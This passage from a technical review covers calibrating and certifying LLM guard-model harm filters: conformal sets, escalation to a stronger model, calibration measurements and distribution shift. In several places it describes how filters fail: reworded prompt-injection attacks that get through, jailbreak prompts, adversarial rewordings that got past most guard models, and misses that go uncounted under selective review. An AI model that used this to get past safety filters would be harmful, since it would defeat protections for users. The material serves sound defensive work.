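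The certificate covers only attackers who try once. In a separate test, the researchers gave the attacker up to 100 reworded versions of each of 30 BIPIA attacks and counted a miss if any version got through. The filter that CRISP certified at 10% missed at most 7%, or two attacks out of 30. A filter from an ordinary prompt optimiser missed 80%. The result is encouraging, but with only 30 attacks, the CRISP filter's true miss rate could be as high as 19.5%.

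### Sending some inputs to a stronger model

Rule C escalates every request with a mixed set. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, instead ask whether escalation would improve the decision. They use a cheap probe on the activations of a small Llama model to score every input. Gemma-3-27B, a much larger model, serves as the expert. A second probe estimates the value of consulting it, which they define as

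value = (expert's probability for the true label) − (first probe's probability for the true label).

If the first probe gives the true label a probability of 0.3 and the expert gives it 0.9, the value is 0.6. Nobody knows the true label of a live input, so the second probe learns to predict the value from past examples. When its estimate exceeds a cutoff, the expert's score replaces the first probe's.

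Two examples show how this differs from escalating uncertain inputs. In one, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The first probe confidently gave the request a low score, which was wrong. A rule based on uncertainty would have kept that classification, but the second probe sent the request to the expert, which classified it correctly. In the other example, the input was a routine report on a wrist scan. The first probe classified it correctly, but the uncertainty rule sent it to the expert, which wrongly classified it as high-stakes.

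The operator can choose between two guarantees. The first limits the share of inputs that go to the expert, and the method looks for the highest accuracy within that limit. The second guarantees a minimum accuracy, and the method looks for the cutoff with the fewest expert calls. In both cases, the method tests a list of cutoffs on held-out data in an order fixed in advance and stops at the first one that fails. Because the order is fixed, the method doesn't have to divide the permitted error among the tests as CPS does.

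Pona and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes inputs, including clinical notes and conversations about online harm. With a budget that allowed up to 35% of inputs to go to the expert, the method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than a rule that sends the most uncertain inputs to the expert. The advantage grew to 6.6 points when they replaced the expert with a weak model that was worse than the first probe on average. In that case, the method sent only about 35% of inputs to the weak model even when the budget was much larger, because further calls would have made the results worse.

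The accuracy guarantee was expensive. The researchers asked for at least 80% accuracy with 90% confidence and repeated the experiment on 500 random splits of the data:

| | With the statistical test | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Splits where the method returned a cutoff | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share of inputs sent to the expert | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |
| Splits where accuracy fell short of 80% | 5.6% | 43.6% |

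The averages exclude the roughly one third of splits where the method found no acceptable cutoff. With about 555 held-out inputs, a cutoff has to reach about 82% in the test to be certified at 80%, and often none did. The first probe alone was about 73% accurate, and sending nearly half of the inputs to a much larger model added roughly nine points. Choosing the cutoff with the fewest expert calls among those that reached 80% in the test cut the number of calls by more than half, but it missed the 80% target almost half the time.

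Neither guarantee limits missed harm. When half of the inputs are high-stakes, a filter with 80% accuracy could miss 40% of them if it made no other mistakes. When harmful inputs are rare, an accuracy guarantee has the same weakness as marginal coverage. An operator could certify the miss rate with the same kind of test by counting only errors on harmful inputs, but Pona and colleagues did not try this. Their data also don't test how filters handle harmful requests, because some high-stakes inputs, such as a doctor's note about a serious illness, are ones that no filter should refuse.

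### Delegation compared with mixed sets

Rule C limits errors before review but not the number of escalations, and delegation with a budget does the opposite. An operator with few reviewers and no tolerance for missed harm would want both limits.

The two methods also choose different requests to escalate. A filter that escalates mixed sets does so whether or not a reviewer could tell which label is right. If the reviewer is a model that makes the same mistakes as the filter, escalation takes time and changes nothing. Estimating how much the reviewer would help avoids some of these wasted calls. It can also catch confident mistakes, as with the question about the car, where a set-valued filter would probably output a single wrong label and not escalate the request. Coverage limits how often this happens but doesn't identify the requests where it does.

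However, the estimates are unreliable. Their rank correlation with the true value was 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Using such estimates to decide which requests the filter answers immediately would be risky.

A combination seems more promising. The filter would answer immediately only if the set is {benign}, as in rule C. For mixed sets, it would use the estimated value to decide which requests to send for review and which to refuse. Refusing a request can't cause a miss, so the limit on misses before review would still hold, and a poor estimate would lead only to extra refusals or wasted reviews. A single score with two cutoffs could work the same way, with the middle band in place of mixed sets.

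### Guard models with a middle verdict

Some guard models already have a third verdict. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which came second on prompts in TRACE, can label a request "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". An operator can refuse controversial requests, answer them or send them to a reviewer. If a reviewer handles them, the filter has the same three actions as rule C and needs no calibration sample.

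Qwen3Guard also has no guaranteed miss rate, because the boundaries of its middle category come from training and aren't set to meet a chosen rate. An operator can still measure the miss rate. Suppose Qwen3Guard labels 3 of 500 harmful requests "safe". With 95% confidence, it then passes at most about 1.5% of such requests without review. If that is too many, the operator can't lower the rate using the verdicts alone. But Qwen3Guard's weights are public, so the operator can read the probability of each verdict and set a cutoff on the probabilities instead.

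A controversial request also differs from an uncertain one. The controversial label is meant for content whose harm depends on the context or on whose standards apply. A guard model may be quite sure that a request is controversial, for example if it asks for arguments in favour of legalising a drug. A mixed set means that the model's scores don't settle which label is right, and a reviewer with more information can often resolve that doubt. For a controversial request, the operator needs a policy, because a reviewer without one would have to guess at it.

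Test scores can hide this difference. TRACE has only two labels for prompts, so scoring Qwen3Guard on it requires counting "controversial" as either safe or unsafe. Counting it as unsafe rather than safe can only lower the miss rate and raise the false refusal rate. A fair comparison with a set-valued filter would report, separately for harmful and harmless requests, how often Qwen3Guard returns "controversial" and how often the filter returns a mixed set.

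## Measurements of how well guard models' probabilities are calibrated

Most of the filters described so far compare a guard model's probability with a cutoff. Coverage holds even if these probabilities are badly calibrated, but the size of the sets depends on them, especially on how confident the model is when it is wrong. Several studies have measured the calibration of guard models' probabilities for the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe", and most of the models they tested are overconfident.

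### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurement of guard models' calibration in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. A guard model writes its verdict as text, so they took the scores it gave to the words "safe" and "unsafe" and rescaled them to add up to 1. They used the larger of the two numbers as the model's confidence in its verdict.

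They then sorted the verdicts into 15 bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

If a model is 95% confident in every verdict and 80% of the verdicts are right, its calibration error is 15%. Six of the nine models can judge prompts:

| Guard model | Average error on prompts | Lowest on any benchmark | Highest on any benchmark |
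|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 4.4% | 33.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 7.6% | 33.4% |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 22.0% | 8.2% | 59.4% |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 22.7% | 8.0% | 50.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 12.2% | 34.7% |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 9.0% | 68.1% |

Most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. The 68.1% error comes from a set of 239 prompts, all harmful, so Llama Guard must have labelled many of them "safe" with high confidence, which is the worst kind of mistake for a filter that relies on a cutoff.

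WildGuard's result on jailbreak prompts, which use tricks to get past a model's safeguards, is more puzzling. It had the best F1 score of the six, 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. Overconfidence can't explain all of that error, because it can't add more than the share of wrong verdicts, which is at most 13.4% at that F1 score. If the F1 score and calibration error describe the same verdicts, at least 21 points must come from bins where WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied. This underconfidence is less dangerous than overconfidence, because a low cutoff still catches a harmful prompt that gets a probability of 0.55 for "unsafe".

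### Thirteen guard models in 2026

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared newer guard models with their own, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides some words of the prompt and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming that the prompt is safe and then that it is unsafe. It chooses the label that helps it fill in the words better. This method is meant to make the model account for the whole text, while an ordinary guard model can react to one alarming phrase.

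The calibration figures below are averages over seven datasets of prompts and responses. The F1 scores leave out one dataset, which has only harmless prompts. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the true label, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

| Guard model | Calibration error | Log loss | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.33 | 84.9% |
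| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.47 | 78.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.48 | 84.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 1.69 | 75.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 | 82.8% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 0.63 | 70.1% |

Qwen3Guard was the best of the thirteen models at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but its calibration was only moderate. Lek and colleagues also measured how often each model gave a wrong verdict with more than 90% confidence. This rate was low for LLaDA-Guard and substantially higher for Qwen3Guard. Part of Qwen3Guard's calibration error may come from the strict mode in which it was tested. Its calibration error was 23.5% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

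The log loss of Llama Guard 4 matters more for a set-valued filter than its calibration error does. A model that gave every label a probability of 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.69, and Llama Guard 4's was more than twice as high. If 15% of its verdicts were wrong and the correct ones added nothing to the loss, the true label would typically have received a probability of about 1 in 76,000 when the verdict was wrong. The calibration error of 12.7% does not show this, because it hardly distinguishes a wrong verdict at 99% confidence from one at 99.999%.

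Calibration errors from different papers are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues measured errors of 14.5%, 13.9% and 13.9% for Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation data and XSTest. Lek and colleagues measured 7.7%, 7.1% and 7.7% on the same three benchmarks. Neither paper explains the gap, which may come from differences in details such as the instructions or how confidence was computed.

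A low calibration error also doesn't mean a model catches harm. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error, 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items.

Hu also found that Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, while OLMo's was 31% and 6%. These figures partly reflect how often each model misclassifies items. Llama, for example, flagged 85% of the harmless items. Every "unsafe" verdict on a harmful item is correct, so even a perfectly calibrated model would look underconfident on harmful items.

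### How a harm category gets its probability

A filter that outputs harm categories needs a probability for each one. Liu and colleagues describe the design that most guard models share. The model first generates "safe" or "unsafe", and it names a category only if the verdict is "unsafe". The probability of a category is therefore a product:

P(weapons) = P(unsafe) × P(weapons given unsafe).

The model stops generating text after a "safe" verdict. To get category probabilities for a request that gets this verdict, the operator has to insert "unsafe" as the verdict instead and read the probabilities of what comes next. The model probably learned to name categories only for harmful requests, so its category probabilities for harmless ones may be close to arbitrary.

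Multiplying the two steps' probabilities means that a confident mistake in the first step leaves the correct category with a very low probability. Suppose a guard model gives "safe" a probability of 0.999 on a request for help with a weapon. The harm categories then share the remaining 0.001, so "weapons" gets only 0.0009 even if the second step gives it a probability of 0.9.

Suppose the operator wants to miss at most 5% of weapons requests and has 99 of them for calibration. The cutoff for "weapons" is the fifth-lowest probability among the 99. If the model made this kind of mistake on five of them, the cutoff is 0.0009 or lower, but with four it might be 0.2 or 0.3. The cutoff falls close to zero once the share of confident misses reaches the permitted error rate.

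A cutoff of 0.0009 adds the label to the sets of many harmless requests. If "safe" gets 0.95 on a harmless request and the second step gives "weapons" only 3% of the remaining 0.05, "weapons" has a probability of 0.0015 and enters the set. If all twelve categories have cutoffs this low, a harmless request with 0.98 for "safe" and the other 0.02 spread evenly has all thirteen labels in its set, because each category gets 0.0017. Rule A refuses such requests and rule C escalates them, even though the guard model correctly rated them as almost certainly harmless.

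A single cutoff on the total probability of harm has the same problem, because it would also have to fall to about 0.001. Separate cutoffs limit the problem to the categories where the model makes confident mistakes. If it makes them only about weapons, the filter adds only the "weapons" label to harmless requests.

The published miss rates suggest this is a real danger. In Hu's test, WildGuard missed 10.9% of harmful items at its normal setting, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. To meet a recall floor of 95%, each would need a cutoff low enough to catch at least half of the harmful items it now misses, and how low that is depends on the probabilities of harm it gave those items.

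ShieldGemma avoids the two-step product because it evaluates one policy at a time and gives each category its own yes-or-no probability. A filter with twelve categories would need twelve runs per request. ShieldGemma's own policy covers only four types of harm, which explains some of its misses.

No published study appears to have measured calibration for each harm category. Liu and colleagues measured it only for the labels "safe" and "unsafe" because guard models and datasets divide harm into different categories, and Lek and colleagues also used two labels. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) comes closest. It reports that more complex probes raised accuracy by almost 10 points for some subcategories of WildGuardMix, including private information and social stereotypes, but it measures calibration only for all prompts together. Operators who want sets of harm categories would have to measure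 calibration for each category themselves.

### What rescaling repairs

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for overconfidence. It divides the model's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities, and an operator chooses T using labelled examples. With T = 5, a probability of 0.999 for "safe" becomes 0.80. The verdict never changes, because the label with the highest score before scaling still has the highest score afterward.

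Hu chose T on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The best values for the six general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which shows how overconfident the models were. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, and for Gemma-2-9B it fell from 16.9% to 3.7%.

Liu and colleagues found that the same method reduced error much less. They chose T on XSTest and used it on all the other benchmarks. The average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0% for WildGuard and did not fall for Llama Guard 3. The two studies tested different models, but the results more likely differed because Hu's examples for choosing T came from the same sources as the test items. An operator should therefore choose T on requests like the ones the filter will receive.

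Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It uses a blank prompt to measure a guard model's bias towards each label, then divides each label's probability by its probability on the blank prompt. These biases are large. When the prompt was a single space, WildGuard assigned "safe" a probability of 99.5%, while the defensive version of Aegis Guard assigned it 29.4%.

Liu and colleagues found that for most guard models, this worked better than temperature scaling on prompts. On jailbreak prompts, it lowered the six models' average error from 50.8% to 43.9%, while temperature scaling lowered the error only to 49.1%.

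The correction raised WildGuard's average error on prompts from 14.4% to 24.1%. Dividing the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" by 0.995 and 0.005 multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, which turns a 0.99 probability of "safe" into a 0.67 probability of "unsafe". Accordingly, WildGuard's error fell to almost zero on the two benchmarks with only harmful prompts and rose to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation data, which are mostly harmless. A blank prompt is safe, so a strong leaning towards "safe" on it may not be a bias.

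Training can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to give consistent scores to paraphrases. This cut Llama Guard models' calibration error on BeaverTails by 35–40%, but the error was still 23–29%.

### When rescaling changes the sets

With only two labels, temperature scaling keeps all requests in the same order, so it has no effect on conformal sets. Contextual calibration also keeps the order within each label, so it has no effect on the sets if each label has its own cutoff.

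With more than two labels, temperature scaling can change how requests rank by a label's probability. Suppose a guard model assigns a probability of 0.20 to each of five labels, including "weapons", for one request. For another, it assigns 0.85 to "benign" and 0.15 to "weapons". At T = 2, the probability of "weapons" stays at 0.20 for the first request and rises to about 0.30 for the second. A cutoff set between the two requests' probabilities would therefore admit "weapons" only for the first request before scaling and only for the second afterward.

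In a two-step guard model, an operator can rescale the verdict alone. This gives the second step more influence on the result, as three invented requests show:

| Request | P(unsafe) | P(weapons given unsafe) | P(weapons) | P(weapons) with T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons request, confidently missed | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0009 | 0.18 |
| Harmless, slightly suspicious | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.0008 | 0.02 |
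| Harmless question about antique guns | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.13 |

Without rescaling, a cutoff that catches the weapons request almost catches the second request too. Rescaling separates the two clearly but brings the question about antique guns much closer to the cutoff. Whether rescaling reduces false refusals overall depends on which kind of harmless request is more common. Nobody seems to have tested this on a guard model.

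Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, tested ordinary temperature scaling on photographs. The average set size hardly changed when they used a plain threshold on each label's probability, but it grew when they used cumulative sums, adding labels until their total probability reached a cutoff. On a dataset with 100 classes, the cumulative-sum sets grew from an average of 5.3 labels to 9.1.

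The larger sets had more even coverage. In the worst-covered 5% of classes, the average gap between actual coverage and the 90% target fell from 12.6 to 9.0 percentage points. On a dataset with ten classes, which is closer to the number of categories in a harm filter, the gap fell from 5.0 to 2.4 points and the average set size grew only from 1.04 to 1.13 labels. However, that classifier was 94.6% accurate, and sets grew more with less accurate classifiers. A guard model is unlikely to identify harm categories that accurately. An operator who needs a guarantee for each category would do better to calibrate each category separately.

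*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares guard models for text and images that output only a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. After reasoning, 99.8% of that model's scores were at zero or one, and rescaling cannot separate tied scores. At a false refusal rate of 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. One label-only model had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

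Tied scores leave a conformal filter with few possible cutoffs. If more than 5% of weapons requests have a score of exactly zero for "weapons", a 95% guarantee puts that label into every set. Reasoning doesn't always make the scores worse, though. Hu tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to reason and found a calibration error of 10.9%, compared with 36.8% for the ordinary version. The reasoning version was right 81.5% of the time, so its calibration error would have been 18.5% if all its confidences had been 100%.

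### Where a classifier is confidently wrong

Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, studied which inputs a standard conformal method fails to cover. They grouped images by the classifier's confidence and by the rank it gave the true label. When the top label was wrong, coverage fell as confidence rose, even after temperature scaling.

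This happens because the method adds up label probabilities, starting with the most likely label, and stops once the total passes the cutoff. If "benign" alone passes the cutoff, no other label is included. If "benign" has only 0.60 on a weapons request, the method goes on to the second label, which may well be "weapons". The method therefore tends to miss harmful requests when the classifier gives "benign" a high probability.

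To detect such cases, Kaur and colleagues use a trust score, which compares a new input with the training examples:

trust = (distance to the nearest example of any other class) / (distance to the nearest example of the predicted class).

Suppose a guard model labels a request "benign", but the request is at distance 2 from the nearest weapons example and 5 from the nearest benign one. The trust score is 2/5 = 0.4, which suggests that the label is wrong. The method then sets the cutoff using both confidence and trust, so that inputs with doubtful labels get larger sets. Kaur and colleagues tried a simple version with a separate cutoff for each group of inputs and another in which the cutoff varies smoothly.

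The gap below is the average distance between actual coverage and the 90% target across the image groups. Places365-LT is a dataset of scene images in which some classes are rare.

| Data | Method | Average set size | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Standard | 4.3 | 33.1 |
| ImageNet | Separate cutoffs | 7.2 | 23.8 |
| ImageNet | Smooth cutoff | 22.4 | 23.7 |
| Places365-LT | Standard | 43.5 | 13.2 |
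| Places365-LT | Separate cutoffs | 38.5 | 11.8 |
| Places365-LT | Smooth cutoff | 37.1 | 11.8 |

Trust scores recovered some of the lost coverage. On ImageNet, the simple version narrowed the coverage gap almost as much as the smooth version, with sets about a third as large. On Places365-LT, both versions made the sets smaller. Coverage was still far from even with either version, although part of the remaining gap is harmless because it comes from easy images with coverage above 90%.

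On photographs of 114 skin conditions, the smooth version raised coverage for the worst-covered skin type only from 86% to 87%, while the sets grew from 27.3 to 30.2 labels.

All of these tests used images. In a harm filter, the trust score would compare numerical representations of requests, and a reworded attack that the guard model misclassifies as harmless may also lie close to harmless examples. The score would be more useful for catching confident mistakes about ordinary wording. The method also targets marginal coverage within each group, so a filter that rarely receives harmful requests would still need separate calibration for each category.

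### Hosted models that hide their probabilities

An operator who uses a hosted language model as a guard model may not get probabilities from it. Jawad and colleagues point this out for Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. Microsoft's guide to running OpenAI's reasoning models on its cloud service also lists token probabilities as unsupported.

For OpenAI, the rule has exceptions. OpenAI's developer reference, *Create chat completion*, warns that support differs between models, especially newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that the original GPT-5 models rejected requests for probabilities but that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned some. The requests they posted had reasoning switched off.

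Several of these models returned the probability of the word they had generated but failed when users asked for the probabilities of alternative words. The one probability is enough for a filter with two verdicts, since the other verdict gets roughly the remainder. For a filter that returns a set of harm categories, the operator would have to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each category.

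Google's Gemini has a similar restriction in at least one interface. In the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin asked about an error and was told that Gemini did not yet support token probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. Support can change with a new version, so an operator should test the exact model and interface before designing a filter around them.

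Two substitutes for token probabilities work with any model. The operator can ask the model to state its confidence, or ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Hu compared both with token probabilities, using a 1-to-10 scale for stated confidence and five answers for agreement. The table shows the error rate among each signal's most confident verdicts, averaged over every possible share of verdicts kept. A lower rate means the signal better separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

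| Model | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Agreement of five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.8% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.2% | 9.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 10.2% | 19.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.7% | 15.2% | 23.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 24.6% | 30.5% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0% | 32.9% | 42.7% |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than raw token probabilities for all six models, but worse at ranking errors. Ranking matters more for conformal sets, so token probabilities are the better choice when they are available. Temperature scaling also closes most of the calibration gap. Stated confidence seems a reasonable replacement when token probabilities are unavailable, and it needs only one answer per request.

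Another weakness of agreement among five answers is that it can take only six values. In Hu's test, gpt-5.4-mini, whose token probabilities are not available, missed 19.4% of the harmful items. If it gave the wrong verdict in all five answers for a little over a quarter of those misses, more than 5% of harmful items would have a harm score of zero, and a filter with a 95% recall floor would have to treat every request as possibly harmful.

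A third option is to train a separate model to predict whether the guard model's verdict is right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests this on 13 datasets not used in training. Even the best-calibrated combination had a calibration error of 20.6%, higher than the average Liu and colleagues measured for WildGuard's own probabilities on prompts. The predictions were still better than assuming every verdict is right, but they helped less when the guard model was strong.

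## When live requests and labels differ from the calibration sample

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only if live requests are exchangeable with the calibration sample. This condition seldom holds for long after deployment, because the filter's users, traffic and software change. Some changes mainly cause misses and others mainly cause false refusals. Coverage can also mislead when the requests stay the same but the labels are wrong.

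### How live traffic departs from the sample

A user who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again. The limit on the miss rate applies to a single attempt, so at 5% per attempt, a user making 14 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and a rewording can lower the guard model's score for harm. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested unsafe examples that five guard models had all flagged correctly. On average, more than 60% of them in adversarial form got past Aegis Defensive and LLM Guard, and more than 90% got past Granite Guardian 5B. Harmless requests keep their old scores, so false refusals don't change at first, but they rise when the operator lowers the cutoffs to catch the rewordings.

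New topics and languages can cause missed harm or over-refusal. A guard model may miss a threat in a language that was rare in its training data, or it may spread its probabilities over many labels for a harmless request, which rule A then refuses. Meanings can also change, and Örnbratt gives the example of a neutral phrase that later becomes toxic.

If only the mix of requests has changed, an operator can give more weight to the calibration requests that resemble live ones. According to Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, this requires that a given request still has the same label probabilities and that the operator knows, or can estimate very accurately, how much the frequency of each kind of request has changed. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the weights from numerical representations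 of prompts, which improved coverage on exam questions from new subjects. The phrase that became toxic breaks the first condition, and weighting can't help with a language missing from the sample.

A rise in the share of harmful requests does not by itself change the miss rate or the false refusal rate of a filter with class-conditional coverage, because each rate concerns only one class. If harmful requests go from 2% to 20% of the same volume of traffic, the filter lets through ten times as many, but a smaller share of its refusals are mistakes. Marginal coverage does depend on that share. A filter that covers 99% of harmless requests and 50% of harmful ones has 98% marginal coverage when 2% of requests are harmful and 89% when 20% are.

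A wave of attacks usually changes the mix of harms as well. Suppose a cutoff on the total probability of harm misses 20% of weapons requests and 3.3% of other harmful requests, and weapons requests make up a tenth of harmful traffic. The overall miss rate is 5%. If weapons requests grow to half of harmful traffic, the miss rate rises to about 12%, even though no request has become harder to classify. Separate guarantees for each category would still hold. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) instead uses a second classifier to estimate which group each input comes from. Its guarantee depends on how well that classifier's probabilities are calibrated, and good calibration is hard to ensure for a new kind of attack.

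Harm can also build up over a conversation in which no single message looks harmful. Annotators who labelled these messages one at a time would call each one "benign", so the set {benign} would count as correct every time. The operator should instead have annotators label the conversation up to a given message, and use only one such example per conversation, because messages from the same conversation resemble each other.

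False refusals also add up over a conversation. If a filter has a 5% chance of refusing each harmless message, independently of the others, 64% of harmless 20-message conversations will contain at least one refusal. A change in conversation length alone can also make a threshold miss its target coverage. *Green SARC* (2026), on controlling the costs of AI agents, set a threshold on short conversations and applied it to long ones. Coverage rose to 98.8% against a target of 90%, and the system rejected work that it should have allowed.

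Operators cause some of these breaks themselves. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) carried a threshold with a 10% error limit over from one prompt template to another. The error rate was 7.8% with a formally worded template and 20.3% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Recalibrating for the reasoning template reduced the share of questions the model answered from 67% to 36%. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found similar failures after changes in a model's numerical precision or in the randomness of its output. Operators should recalibrate the filter after editing a guard model's instructions or compressing the model.

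### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès's method, adaptive conformal inference, works without exchangeability. It adjusts the error rate that sets the threshold after every request:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t)).

Here α is the target error rate, α(t) is the rate in use for request t, and γ is a step size. The error is 1 if the set omitted the true label and 0 if it contained it. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a correct set raises the rate by 0.0005 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.0045, so nine correct sets offset one error. A short run looks like this:

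| Request | Rate in use | True label in the set? | Next rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | yes | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | yes | 0.1010 |
| 3 | 0.1010 | no | 0.0965 |
| 4 | 0.0965 | no | 0.0920 |
| 5 | 0.0920 | yes | 0.0925 |

With 1,000 calibration scores, the threshold has moved from the 900th lowest score to the 908th, so the next sets will be slightly larger.

The long-run error rate must approach α whatever the requests are. If α(t) falls below 0, the filter outputs every label and can't make an error, so α(t) goes back up. If α(t) rises above 1, the filter outputs no labels, which is always an error, so α(t) comes back down. α(t) therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits how far the total number of errors can drift from the target. If α(1) = 0.1, the average error rate over T requests is within 181/T of the target. Because the argument assumes nothing about where requests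 come from, it holds even when users react to the filter, unlike the guarantee of Skalse and colleagues.

This bound tightens slowly. After 1,000 requests it still allows an error rate of 28%, and it takes 18,100 requests to come within one percentage point of the target. Gibbs and Candès's results on stock prices were much better than the bound, with coverage close to 90% over two-year windows, while a fixed threshold failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. With a larger γ, the method reacts faster but set sizes vary more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that much of the original theory beyond the long-run bound requires a fixed model and fixed reference scores, although both need updating when the data change.

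Like marginal coverage, this long-run average can hide missed harm when harmful requests are rare. It also doesn't protect any single request, since a filter that outputs every label for nine requests and no labels for the tenth still meets the target. In a quiet period, 200 correct sets in a row raise the allowed error rate from 0.1 to 0.2, so the filter can be at its most lenient just as an attack begins.

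The operator could run a separate update for each harm category. But if twelve categories share 2% of traffic equally, each accounts for one request in 600, and getting a category within one percentage point of its target would take nearly 11 million total requests.

### Nobody checks the answered requests

Adaptive conformal inference also needs the true label after every decision, but a harm filter's own decisions determine which requests get labelled. Statisticians call such data selectively labelled. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the medical version, verification bias, in which estimates of diagnostic accuracy can be wrong if only some patients get a definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the affected fields.

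Rule C can make a filter stop escalating requests if reviewers see only the escalated ones. Suppose the only labels are "benign" and "harmful". Every escalated set then contains both labels, including the true one, so the recorded error is always zero. Misses occur only in requests that are not escalated, so they are never counted. Each review therefore raises α(t), and the sets shrink until none contains both labels.

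If reviewers also check refusals, for example when users appeal, they can find false refusals but still no misses. In the earlier example with 10,000 requests, they could find all 490 immediate false refusals but none of the 10 harmful requests that the filter answered immediately.

More data of the same kind does not solve this. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that the error rate among labelled cases can differ from the true rate however large the sample is. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples also often fail. Weighting can make up for requests that reviewers see too rarely, but here reviewers never see the requests that were answered.

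The operator therefore has to review some requests at random, as Skalse and colleagues do, including ones that the filter would have answered. But misses are rare, so a small audit can easily contain none. In the example, 10 of about 6,280 answered requests are harmful, and a random sample of 300 answered requests would include no harmful ones about 62% of the time.

Other methods work with partial feedback. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, assume that the true label becomes known only if the set contains it, as when a user picks the right document from a list. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops their assumption that the data come from one fixed source. Wang and Qiao (2024), in *Efficient Online Set-valued Classification with Bandit Feedback*, present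 a method that needs feedback only on whether one chosen label was right and aims for coverage of each class. All three methods use feedback on their own predictions, which may be missing when a filter lets a harmful request through, because a user who has just received a harmful answer has no reason to report it.

### The true label is what an annotator wrote

Coverage is measured against annotators' labels, and annotators often disagree. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel 1,275 WildGuardMix prompts to which a classifier had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Kappa between annotators was 0.55, and the new labels matched the original ones for only 72% of prompts. Annotators surely agree more on ordinary traffic, but prompts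 like these are the kind that produce mixed sets.

How often people disagree on a label also depends on the type of harm. *DisaBench* (2026) had annotators judge whether language models' responses were harmful to disabled people. The annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 responses, with an average kappa of 0.31. Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping and close to chance on pity, where kappa was 0.09.

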